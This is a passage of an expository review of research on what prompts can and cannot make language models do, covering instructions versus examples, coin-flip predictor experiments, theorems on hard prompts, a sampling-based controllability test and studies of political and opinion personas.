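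The correlation of 0.98 slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because most of the omitted steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the curves have long flat stretches that are easy to match. Predicting how many examples it takes to raise the probability above 50% is harder, and the correlation there was still 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B. But these results concern averages, so the formula may do much worse on a single prompt, and using it on a new task requires first collecting data to fit it.

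Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about reversed labels. The paper argues that a few examples cannot override the meaning that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters have already learned for a label. Its main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

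The other results are more informative. With no examples, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B labelled 90.4% of film-review sentences correctly. After eight examples with "POS" and "NEG" swapped, it gave the swapped label 52.6% of the time. If these shares are read as probabilities, the eight examples shifted the log-odds by about 2.3, which brought the model to the middle of the curve, where the experiment stopped. An even split could also mean that the examples confused the model. Longer prompts can separate the two explanations, and with enough examples the model in Bigelow and colleagues' test did switch to the rotated labels. Krishna Kumar's evidence seems to show that eight examples are not enough to make the model switch, but it does not show that prompting cannot do so.

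### Steering with text that looks irrelevant

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) seem to show in *Spurious Prompts* that text unrelated to an answer can still affect it, which shouldn't happen if prompts work by supplying evidence. They had one model, Qwen3.5-27B, write 24 system prompts that avoided the topic of the task, and a filter rejected any that used forbidden words. They kept the five that best produced the behaviour they wanted, had the model write variations on those, and repeated this for three rounds. One aim was to get even numbers as answers to grade-school maths problems, whatever the correct answer was, and another was to get primes. The table compares these prompts with direct orders such as "Always pick an even number".

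| Model | Even, direct order | Even, found text | Prime, direct order | Prime, found text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.8% | 75.2% | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.5% | 68.6% | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 77.9% | 72.6% | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.5% | 68.9% | 65.7% | 15.4% |

The found text works slightly better than the instruction in the two smallest models and much worse in the largest. It's hard to tell whether the found text had any effect, because the paper doesn't give the share of even or prime answers without steering. The found text produced primes at nearly the same rate in four very different models, which suggests that primes may simply come up about 15% of the time in this test.

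Steering a model toward an answer's position gives clearer results. On OpenBookQA's science questions, Llama-3.2-1B chose option A 35.2% of the time when told "Always pick the first answer". A prompt found by search raised that to 81.5%.

These texts are more relevant than they look, though. The example for even numbers describes someone tuning instruments in a forgotten hall, and calls for an answer with "harmonic doubling" and "the stability of a matched pair". The example for primes calls for a result that nobody could arrange in rows. The one for option A describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. Batorski and colleagues checked that the prompts they found had little similarity to descriptions of the benchmarks, but a text can be unrelated to school maths and still hint at evenness. On the Bayesian account, such hints are evidence, and a small model may respond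 to them more than to an explicit instruction.

Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with this. They replaced most of each prompt with meaningless strings, leaving a few readable phrases such as "No extra text". On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, this reduced how often Qwen3.5-27B chose option A from 99.7% to 56.7%, as the account would predict if the hint had produced the effect. But when the aim was correct answers, the mostly meaningless prompts scored 55.2%, about the same as the coherent found text (54.4%) and well above the best ordinary prompt (41.1%). Meaningless strings can hardly be evidence about chemistry, but the readable phrases were instructions to answer briefly in a fixed format. This may therefore be another case where better formatting looks like better ability, though no experiment in the paper isolates the effect of formatting.

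Even without hidden hints, the best prompt for a behaviour may not resemble that behaviour. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, show this with a predictor trained on sequences of coin flips. Half the training coins land heads 20% of the time and half 70%. A run of only heads is better at making the predictor treat the next flip as coming from a 70% coin than a typical run from such a coin. Three heads make the 70% coin 98% likely, while two heads and a tail make it 82% likely. If the training coins had covered every bias equally, a long run of heads would instead have made the predictor give heads a probability close to 100%. Someone who didn't know the training data would not see why the best prompt works, and would have no reason to expect it to work on another model. The prompts found in Batorski and colleagues' study transferred poorly. With one of them,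 OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on the maths problems, but Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8%, compared with 53.2% using a prompt found for that model.

So most of the steering results fit the account, but that is partly because it could fit many different results. It describes how pieces of evidence combine, but not how much evidence a given sentence carries for a particular model, which has to be measured.

### Choosing between an instruction and more examples

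A clear instruction can in principle replace many examples. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measured how many. Their prompts list numbers scattered around a hidden average, with a standard deviation of 60, and ask for the next number. Some add a description, for instance that the average came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. The description is six times as precise as a single number, which makes it worth 6² = 36 of them. If four listed numbers average 560, the best prediction is

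(36 × 510 + 4 × 560) / 40 = 515.

When they answered without reasoning first, none of the five models tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, got even a third of the description's value. With reasoning, four of six, including those two, predicted almost as well as the formula. An earlier paper, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), found a similar neglect of stated facts in small open models. When told how often a coin lands heads, base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% whatever the stated figure, and instruction-tuned models did only somewhat better. Listing actual flips worked better. Predictions improved noticeably after three flips, but weren't fully accurate even after 100. For a precise instruction, turning on reasoning may do more than adding examples.

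Instructions can also be wrong for the task, as when a system prompt is left over from an earlier version of a product. Nguyen and colleagues calculate how much this possibility reduces the value of a task description in a problem with five unknown quantities. A very precise description that certainly applies is worth 106 examples, but one with a 10% chance of belonging to some other task is worth only 4.7. Without examples to check the description against, the best predictor has to hedge, so at least 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the original squared error remains however precise the description is. Once the prompt contains 100 examples, the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5, because the examples show whether it applies. An instruction that might not fit the case should therefore come with a few examples.

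Repeating an instruction is a poor substitute for adding examples. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) argue in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that copies of one instruction count as a single piece of evidence, while each new example can add its own. This conclusion depends on their assumptions about how prompts arise in training, so a real model may still react to repetition.

An example adds evidence only if the unwanted behaviour would have produced a different answer. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris", pairs that fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". Both rules make these examples equally likely, so the evidence term is log 1, which is zero, and more pairs like them would not change it. "Australia → Sydney" rules out "name the capital". In a test that asked for the sport associated with a country, Qwen3-235B was 60% accurate with eight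 examples that identified the rule and 20% accurate with eight ambiguous ones.

The consistency of the examples also matters. When every example used × for addition, the model's predictions stabilized as more examples were added, but when the symbol varied between examples, they stayed erratic even with many examples.

Adding a few examples to a prompt doesn't always help. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), adding three examples to simple instructions increased the share of acceptable outputs for 12 of 20 models. Model size didn't predict which models improved. The Qwen models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters did, while those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion did not.

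In practice, the first step is to run the request with and without the instruction, often enough to estimate both rates, and convert the rates to log-odds. The difference is the instruction's effect for that model and task. If the instruction raises the behaviour's rate from 1% to 17%, the log-odds must rise by another 1.6 to reach 50%, or by 4.5 to reach 95%. On the invented square-root curve, that takes 3 examples for 50% and 21 for 95%. Without the instruction, it would take 21 and 57, assuming that the effects of instructions and examples add up as those of steering and examples did. If the first dozen well-chosen examples barely change the log-odds, the prior may be too low for a prompt of practical length to overcome, or no prompt may be able to produce the behaviour.

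## Checking whether any prompt can produce the behaviour you want

A prompt can fail because nobody has found the right wording, or because no wording would work. These are hard to tell apart in a large language model, because its training text is too varied for anyone to say exactly what the model learned from it. Genewein and colleagues therefore studied networks small enough to compare with exact calculations. They trained a one-layer transformer (a tiny version of the kind of network behind most language models) and an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time) to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a single coin, and the coins' biases (their probabilities of landing heads) were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

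The best possible predictor for such coins follows a rule due to Laplace. After *h* heads and *t* tails, it gives heads a probability of

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2).

A prompt for this predictor is a series of flips placed before the ones it has to predict. A prompt of one head and seven tails makes it start out like a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads, since (1 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.2. But the predictor keeps adapting to new flips, so if five heads follow, its prediction rises to 7/15, or about 0.47, while the real coin's chance of heads stays the same. A longer prompt reduces this drift. With 199 heads and 799 tails, the prediction again starts at 0.2, and five more heads raise it only to 0.204. So a long enough prompt can bring the predictor as close to this target as needed.

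### A target that no run of flips can reach

Suppose someone picks at random between a coin of bias 0.2 and a coin of bias 0.8, then flips the chosen coin repeatedly. The ideal predictor for this mixture starts at 0.5, moves towards 0.2 or 0.8 as the first few flips indicate which coin was picked, and then stays near that value. The table compares it with Laplace's rule when every flip lands heads.

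| Heads so far | Ideal for the mixture | Laplace's rule, no prompt | Laplace's rule after a prompt of 3 heads and 3 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Without a prompt, the predictor's probability of heads climbs past 0.80 because it learned in training that some coins land heads 95% of the time. With the balanced prompt, the probability rises too slowly at the start and still passes 0.80 in the end. Other prompts fail too, because after any run of flips, the predictor's distribution over the coin's possible biases has a single peak, at the share of heads so far. More flips can move or narrow that peak, but they can't split it into the two peaks the mixture requires, at 0.2 and 0.8.

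Genewein and colleagues generalise this to targets that mix several tasks. If the predictor assigns ever more probability to one task as the prompt grows, a prompt can perfectly match only a single task from training. It can't perfectly match a mixture, even when training covered every task in it.

The predictor can imitate a single coin, such as one with bias 0.5, so this limit doesn't explain why GPT-4o couldn't give A 70% of the time and B 30%. A closer parallel is a prompt that should make a model play either a beginner or an expert, chosen at random for each conversation, and keep that role throughout.

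Their other limit concerns substantially new tasks, which require behaviour unlike anything the predictor learned. If training gave such a task a probability of exactly zero, the prior in the log-odds formula is minus infinity and no evidence can raise it. A bias of exactly 0.2 may never have come up in training, but the network can still handle it because it learned to handle every bias around it. The researchers acknowledge that it's much less clear what counts as substantially new for a large language model. They cite work by Aleksandar Petrov's group (2024), which found that prompts can bring out skills a model already has but may not teach it tasks that need new patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens.

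The limit on mixtures has exceptions. A predictor trained on only two kinds of coin, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, already predicts their mixture, and a balanced prompt doesn't change that. An unusual prompt can also make a predictor less certain. Suppose 99% of the training coins were fair and 1% never landed heads. Seven tails in a row raise the probability of a tails-only coin from 1% to 56%, so the predictor goes from near certainty that the coin is fair to a roughly even mixture of the two.

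Another exception is a predictor trained on some sequences that open with a description of the mixture to follow. The researchers consider this construction artificial, but a language model can be prompted in a way that is a little like it. A user can write "choose one of these two roles at random and keep to it", and the training text presumably contains people following such instructions. The coin result is therefore a reason to test a mixed target carefully, but it doesn't prove that a language model will fail.

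### Learned vectors in place of words

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, so a text prompt can supply only the vectors for tokens in the model's vocabulary. In *soft prompting*, software adjusts the vectors directly, in small steps and without changing the model's weights, until the model does well on the target task. The resulting vectors don't have to match any token.

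The coin experiments show how much freedom this adds. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 possible prompts of six flips, and none matched the coin of bias 0.2, because after six flips Laplace's rule can predict 1/8 or 2/8 but nothing in between, and its prediction keeps changing with later flips. Six learned vectors, each with 128 numbers, brought both networks to the ideal prediction. The tuning used sequences of 50 flips, and the vectors worked almost as well on sequences of 200.

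On the mixture, learned vectors improved the predictions but didn't reach the ideal, even when 25 vectors were used instead of six. In the transformer, changing the weights did reach it, both through full retraining and through LoRA, which trains a small addition to the existing weights. These methods change how the network updates its predictions after each flip, while a prompt has to work with the way the network already updates them.

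Learned vectors don't always act as evidence about the task. The researchers also tuned vectors for a transformer with random weights and got close to the ideal on the mixture, though performance fell off quickly beyond 50 flips. This transformer had learned nothing about coins, so the vectors must have been driving its internal activity directly. The same method barely affected an untrained LSTM. The researchers expect soft prompting to beat careful wording in large models too, given enough examples to tune on, but they are extrapolating from very small networks. Soft prompting also requires access to the model's inputs that someone typing into a chat assistant doesn't have.

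### Theorems about ordinary text prompts

Most people can only prompt a model with text, using what are called hard prompts because they are made of real tokens. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several results about what these prompts can do for a transformer with fixed weights. In the paper, a task is a list of questions, each with one exact answer, and the same prompt goes before every question. The prompt succeeds if the model gives the exact answers a high enough probability, measured by the average of −log(probability) over the list. The prompt's length can be at most *c* times the length of the longest answer raised to the power *d*.

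One theorem shows that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a task with a single question. The proof turns a known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a search for a prompt. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The proof uses a transformer in which each variable has its own token, and a token that appears often enough in the prompt counts as true. Each token of the required answer corresponds to a condition and becomes likely only if the prompt satisfies that condition. A working prompt therefore always gives a solution to the puzzle. If no prompt works, the only solutions still possible are the ones that make every variable true or every variable false, and both are easy to check. No known method always finds the best prompt in polynomial time, and one that did would also solve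 3-SAT and every other NP problem in polynomial time.

This is a worst-case result for a network designed to make the search hard. It also covers only the very best prompt. Yu and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply to methods that stop at a prompt better than its near neighbours, as most practical searches do. Batorski and colleagues, for example, searched for and found effective prompts without needing the best possible ones. The theorem does rule out a general shortcut for deciding whether a good prompt exists, so a failed search doesn't prove that there isn't one.

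Another theorem shows that no fixed model can be prompted to do every task. For some lists of questions and some required level of accuracy, every transformer has a set of answers that no prompt within the length limit can produce. The proof uses two questions to which any transformer's outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the model can't give a different required answer to each with high probability.

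The same paper proves that if the designer knows the questions and the maximum answer length before choosing the weights, there is a transformer that text prompts can steer to any set of answers. The impossibility appears only when answers can be arbitrarily long. Real products always cap answer length, so the theorem alone doesn't show that any particular request is out of reach. But the positive result isn't much help to someone writing a prompt, because it depends on the designer choosing the weights.

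### Very short and very long prompts

Short prompts can't reliably produce every longer answer, because there are too few of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ possible ten-token prompts and 50,000²⁰ possible twenty-token answers. Each prompt can make at most one answer more than 50% likely, so nearly all the answers have no ten-token prompt that does this, though nearly all of them are also gibberish that nobody would want.

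Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the average loss per token, where a token's loss is −log of its probability. As the answer grows, the prompt's share of the text shrinks and its influence on later tokens fades. They conclude that a short prompt does little to help a model with a long task it couldn't already do.

A complete change of behaviour can barely move the average per token, however. Suppose "Answer in French" adds 14 to the log-probability of the first French word and changes nothing after that, because the rest of the reply follows from the French already written. Over 1,400 tokens, the average changes by just 0.01, yet that reply is now 1.2 million times more likely. The theorem is a serious limit on a short prompt that has to keep correcting the model throughout, as with a long proof that it would otherwise get wrong, but much less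 of a limit on an instruction that only has to start the answer in the right direction.

Very long prompts fail because the question has almost no effect on the answer. The paper proves that, once a prompt is long enough compared with the answer, a model gives almost the same probability to a given answer for any two questions of the same length that end in the same token. If ten such questions have ten different answers, the model would typically give the correct answer a probability of about one in ten, no better than guessing among the ten. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's length can avoid both problems, but the proof again uses specially designed transformers.

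The theorem shows only that there is a length beyond which a prompt is too long, and that length depends on the model. A current assistant can still tell one question from another with a system prompt of thousands of tokens. The proof also assumes a simplified transformer without the normalisation layers of real models, and under its definition, a correct answer in different words is a failure.

A small test with real models supports a milder version of these results. The test used 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt was "Please provide a strict proof step by step." The medium prompt was a hint that gave the main idea of the problem's solution in about a tenth of the solution's length, and the long prompt contained all 90 hints. The table gives the number of problems solved on the first attempt.

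| Model | No prompt | Short instruction | The problem's own hint | All 90 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The third column is no surprise, since a hint taken from the solution should help. In the last column, every model solved fewer problems with 90 hints than with one, and in one example the model used a method from a hint for a different problem. But all four still did far better than with no prompt, so the long prompt hadn't made them lose track of the questions. The counts in the first two columns are identical for all four models, and identical again when each model had ten attempts per problem, which is suspicious because the answers involve random sampling.

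The same paper also bounds how far a prompt's success rate on a set of test cases can differ from its success rate on new ones. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound requires about 890,000 test cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. It requires so many because the guarantee has to hold for every possible prompt at once, including one that a search picked because it happened to suit those cases. Someone who has already chosen a prompt can use a standard inequality to get the same guarantee from 185 new cases.

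### How much a prompt can store

These limits are compatible with several proofs that prompting is universal. In 2025, for instance, Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that a single transformer can carry out any computation if it gets the right prompt. Such proofs show that some set of weights exists for which prompts can do everything, but a user has to work with weights that came out of training on ordinary text. Some of the proofs also use learned vectors as prompts, and these can do things that text can't.

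Such constructions can be far from real models. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated that the prompt length one of them needs to store two question-and-answer pairs, each two tokens long, is more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰. The universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt can also bring an idealised predictor, which considers every possible computer program, close to any target a computer could calculate. However, the prompt may have to be extremely long, and nobody knows whether short ones would do.

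Meyer and colleagues prove limits on prompting that hold for any transformer, whatever its weights, and for prompts made of learned vectors as well as text. The number of arbitrary question-and-answer pairs that a prompt can make a model reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Beyond a certain number of pairs, which depends on the model, the share of possible answer sets that a prompt of any length could produce falls exponentially. The proofs rely on a bound on how much a transformer's output can change when its input changes slightly.

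That result depends on the pairs being arbitrary. If a model already knows how to double a number, the instruction "double the number" covers endless pairs in three words. A price list with thousands of unrelated entries can't be shortened this way, so each entry takes up part of what the prompt can store. Models may also start losing track of a long list well before they reach any theoretical limit, so you have to test how long a list works in practice.

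### Testing a model by sampling prompts

This theory doesn't show whether a particular model can produce a particular behaviour. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that Apple released in January 2026, tests this using a method from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights. The tester chooses a set of prompts to draw from, a set of conversation openings, and a way to measure the output, such as a program that scores formality from 0 to 1. The tester then divides the scores into bins.

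The *reachable set* from an opening contains every measured result that an allowed prompt or sequence of prompts can produce from there. The *controllable set* contains the results that are reachable from every opening. Because that standard is strict, the method also allows a looser one, which includes any result reachable from at least a share 1 − α of the openings (90% when α = 0.1).

Sampling can't find results that almost never occur. The tester therefore sets a threshold *p* and ignores any bin whose probability is lower than that when the prompts come at random from the chosen collection. If there are *N* bins, the number of prompts to try from each opening is

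m ≥ max(N, log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p)),

where δ_R is the acceptable risk of missing a reachable bin. The reasoning is short. A bin with probability *p* escapes all *m* prompts with probability (1 − p)^m, and with *N* bins the chance of missing at least one is at most *N* times that. The number of openings is

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α),

where ε limits how much the estimated controllable set can wrongly include, and δ_C is the acceptable risk of exceeding that limit.

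Take 10 bins, p = 0.05 and α = 0.1, with δ_R = 0.001 and δ_C = ε = 0.05. The first formula gives

log(0.0001) / log(0.95) ≈ 179.6,

so 180 prompts from each opening. The second gives

log(0.0025) / log(0.9) ≈ 56.9,

so 57 openings. The whole test takes 180 × 57 = 10,260 conversations. Its overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k = 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, or roughly 90%.

δ_R has to be very small because the risk builds up over the 57 openings. Raising it to 0.05 would cut the number of prompts per opening to 104, but the guaranteed confidence would fall to about 5%. For a single opening, 0.05 is a reasonable choice. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, by comparing 200 repetitions of the test with a reference set of 10,000 responses. The guarantee held, and about 40 prompts would have been enough. The formula is cautious because it makes no assumptions about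 how the model works.

Many people only want to know whether a prompt can produce one behaviour from one opening. If 59 prompts drawn at random all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of prompts from that collection would succeed. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 failures with no successes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. For a toxicity test with 8 bins, p = 0.001 and a risk of 0.05, the paper recommends 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. The smaller number seems to come from dividing a base-10 logarithm by a natural one, when both should have the same base.

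### Which levels of formality a model can reach

In the main language experiment, three small models had to write stories with a stated level of formality, such as 25%. A separate model scored each story. If the score didn't match the requested level, the next message gave the requested and actual scores and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. The model had five attempts. The conversations began with varied openings unrelated to the task.

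Without examples, none of the three models could reach the full range of formality within five turns, and all leaned towards formal writing. Adding five worked examples to the first request let Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B cover the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. Five examples and a single attempt covered more of the range than five rounds of feedback without examples for Qwen and Gemma, but less for SmolLM.

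A model may be able to reach every level of formality without producing the level someone asks for. If a request for 30% formality gives 70%, and a request for 60% gives 30%, both results count as reachable. When Qwen3 models were prompted without examples, the share of the range they could reach rose steadily from 0.6 billion parameters to 14 billion. But the 14-billion model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for scores chosen at random. Most of the improvement in accuracy came between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. All of these models are small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

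Feedback helped Qwen3-4B, which had the five examples, get close to one formality target but not another. Asked for 25.65% formality, it wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After the correction, its complaint about being fed up with the rain scored 25.24%. Asked for 96.31% in another conversation, it began with a stiff paragraph that scored 99.72%, then tried "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which was still too formal at 99.64%. It changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and on the last attempt went back to "at once". The feedback was accurate every time, but the model changed only a word or two at the end of a sentence that was formal throughout.

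A model's results on one task did not reliably predict its results on another. Qwen3-4B followed formality requests most closely of the three, but when asked for a sentence with a given average word length, it could reach only 7% of the range, against 18% for SmolLM and 61% for Gemma. It tended to produce stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat." A high average can also hide failures. SmolLM usually gave the right kind of number when asked for an odd or an even one, but Cheng and colleagues still classed it as not controllable on this task because its success depended on how the conversation had begun.

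A failed test covers only the prompts that the tester sampled. The formality requests all used one template with different numbers in it, so the result for SmolLM shows only that the missing levels have a probability below 5% when prompts come from that template, with the test's usual margin of error. A prompt that wasn't sampled, such as one describing a teenager texting a friend, might still make SmolLM write informally. The guarantee also stops applying if the tester changes the scoring program or the kind of opening.

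The choice of prompts matters more than the number. Testing ten thousand variations on one sentence tells the tester little about whether examples, roles or a different order of instructions would work, so the collection should mix these from the start. It should also include the strongest prompts found so far, because a random draw may miss them. The toolkit keeps every prompt with its result, so if the behaviour appears even once, the tester can rerun that prompt to see how reliably it works.

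## Steering opinions and personas

Telling a model it is an expert doesn't give it knowledge it lacks, but steering its opinions may not require new knowledge. A model trained on both sides of the gun control debate should be able to argue either. A user can request one side with a persona prompt, which describes the kind of person whose answers they want. To judge whether the prompt worked, a tester has to compare the model's answers before and after it with the answers expected of that persona.

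### Scoring the distance moved

Miehling and colleagues, who compare a model's answers before and after adding statements of principle to its system prompt, combine these three in a *steerability index*. Their benchmark covers 32 traits, such as agreeableness and the belief that the ends justify the means. For each trait, yes-or-no answers give the model's profile, which estimates how likely it is to answer in the trait's direction. The target is an extreme profile in which every answer points the same way. For each direction,

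index = (distance from default to target − distance from steered profile to target) / distance between the two extremes.

An index of 0 means no movement, and a negative index means the model moved in the wrong direction. Strictly, each profile is a probability distribution, and the distance between two profiles is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average shift in probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Simple percentages are a close enough approximation for an example.

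The index measures how far a prompt moves a model from its default, without correcting for how much room the default leaves. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 70% of the time by default, 90% with agreeable principles in the prompt and 20% with disagreeable ones. The index is (0.3 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.2 upwards and (0.7 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.5 downwards, which makes the model look much easier to make disagreeable. However, the prompts moved it a similar share of the available distance each way, 67% upwards and 71% downwards.

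This affects one of the benchmark's main findings, that models move further in the negative direction. With a single steering statement, Llama-3-8B moved an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. It must therefore have had at least 0.56 of room below its default, which leaves at most 0.44 above. So it used at least half of its upward room, and the asymmetry is smaller than it looks. The starting point of IBM's Granite-7B can't explain its low scores of 0.05 and 0.16, because a model with little room in one direction has plenty in the other.

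More statements usually moved a model further, and the more capable models levelled off sooner. A single statement could change the tone completely. When asked whether it often starts arguments, Llama-3-8B replied by default that it was a neutral assistant without personal opinions. When given the principle "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness", it answered that it loved to stir the pot. All six models in the benchmark are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the benchmark is mainly useful for its method.

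### Twelve political personas

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) applied similar measurements to seven newer commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Each model answered a 70-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 on four axes (economics, diplomacy, government and society). Twelve personas, described in 70 to 250 words each, pushed the models in four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths. Each model answered every item ten times with each persona and ten times with none, which gave 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers.

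Bućan and colleagues conclude that the prompt matters more than the model. The persona accounted for 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in society scores, while the choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%, respectively.

Those shares depend heavily on the choice of personas. The researchers acknowledge that the large share for personas is "partly by construction", since they wrote the personas to span the political range. The table shows how the shares for the economic results would change if every persona had moved every model only a third or a tenth as far, with the lasting differences between models and the random variation unchanged.

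| Movement caused by the personas | Persona | Model | Persona and model in combination | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 88% | 2.5% | 8% | 1% |
| A third as far | 69% | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| A tenth as far | 20% | 56% | 2% | 22% |

If the personas were a tenth as strong, results from the same seven models would support the opposite conclusion. Bućan and colleagues cite an audit of 26 models that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire. In that audit, the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance.

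They defend the small share for models as a real finding, arguing that a model that resisted the personas would have raised it. But most of that resistance would have counted towards the combined effect of persona and model, which is three to seven times as large as the effect of the model alone. If one model's answers stay the same under personas that push equally far left and right, its average score remains close to the other models' averages, so its resistance adds little to the effect of the model alone.

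The distances are easier to interpret than the shares. Averaged over the twelve personas, Kimi K2 moved 33 points and DeepSeek, which moved least, 24. A neutral persona as long as the strongest political ones moved DeepSeek only 4 points, so the effect doesn't come from adding text. Long political personas do shift these models' answers a long way, but the questionnaire may exaggerate the shift because it forces each answer into one of five labels. The models chose the neutral label 38% of the time without a persona and 2% under the strongest left-wing one. Written answers could have kept more of the ambivalence.

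The audit also found that personas moved the models further in some directions than in others, partly because of where the models started. The strongest right-wing economic persona moved them 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. Six of the seven models started on the left, so they had further to move right. The left-wing persona brought the models closer to its target, within 8 points compared with 11 for the right-wing one. On the government axis, the models started near the middle, at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them to about 6, which was 89% of the available distance, and the libertarian persona moved them to about 85, which was 67%. The starting point therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the asymmetry on that axis.

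A more extreme persona didn't always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left-wing persona than under the middle one. Training against extreme positions could cause this. The questionnaire could too, because a revolutionary might reject a modest reform that a social democrat supports.

Other research found that system prompts had much less effect. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, asked models yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom after instructions such as "Behave as a person with a left ideology". Most of the models they tested, including GPT-4.1, barely changed their answers, and spelling out the ideology's position on nine topics made little difference. Giving the models four examples of political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers had more effect,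 and the effect grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

But when the researchers reversed the test questions, so that "yes" became the less liberal answer, most of the models moved in the wrong direction. Perhaps the examples had changed how readily those models said yes without changing their politics. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano moved in the intended direction with both versions of the questions. In a final test that mixed the two versions, they adapted in all six languages, while Llama-3.3-70B hardly moved in English. The audit's large effects therefore probably depend on recent models as well as long personas, and a short label may have very little effect on an older or smaller model.

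### Why single questions are harder to steer than averages

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the audit. In the study, 13 models commented on 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing view. A panel of three models, two of them also among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). For five of the models, the system prompt also assigned one of three personas based on the Pew Research Center's types of American voter. The persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variance in the scores, and differences between the news items accounted for 58% to 66%.

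Much of this disagreement comes from what the two studies compared. The audit's figures leave only about 1% of the variance for anything other than persona and model, which suggests that it averaged over the 70 questions before comparing personas. Since every persona faced the same questions, the differences between questions cancelled out. Fu and colleagues compared single comments, which also vary with the topic and the evidence in the news item. They also used fewer personas, including a centrist.

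Both results can therefore be right, because a persona can reliably shift a model's average position and still poorly predict its answer on a single issue. If a character needs to oppose rent control, saying so in the prompt is more reliable than expecting "conservative" to imply it.

### Positions that personas did not reach

A few models resisted a persona that worked on most others. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. A judge model rated each written answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). One system prompt cast the model as a "staunch defender" of individual rights, and another as a staunch defender of government authority.

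In English, the average gap between the two personas was 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without a persona, one of the lowest scores, but almost 5 as a defender of government authority. A low score without a persona therefore did not show that a model was hard to steer. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, stayed at 2.4 even under the government persona.

For most models, personas worked better in English than in Romanian or Chinese, but Claude was hardest to steer in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training in English doesn't fully carry over to other languages. That would fit a limit created by post-training, though the experiment can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the languages. The study tried only one wording of the government persona, so another prompt might take Claude above 2.4.

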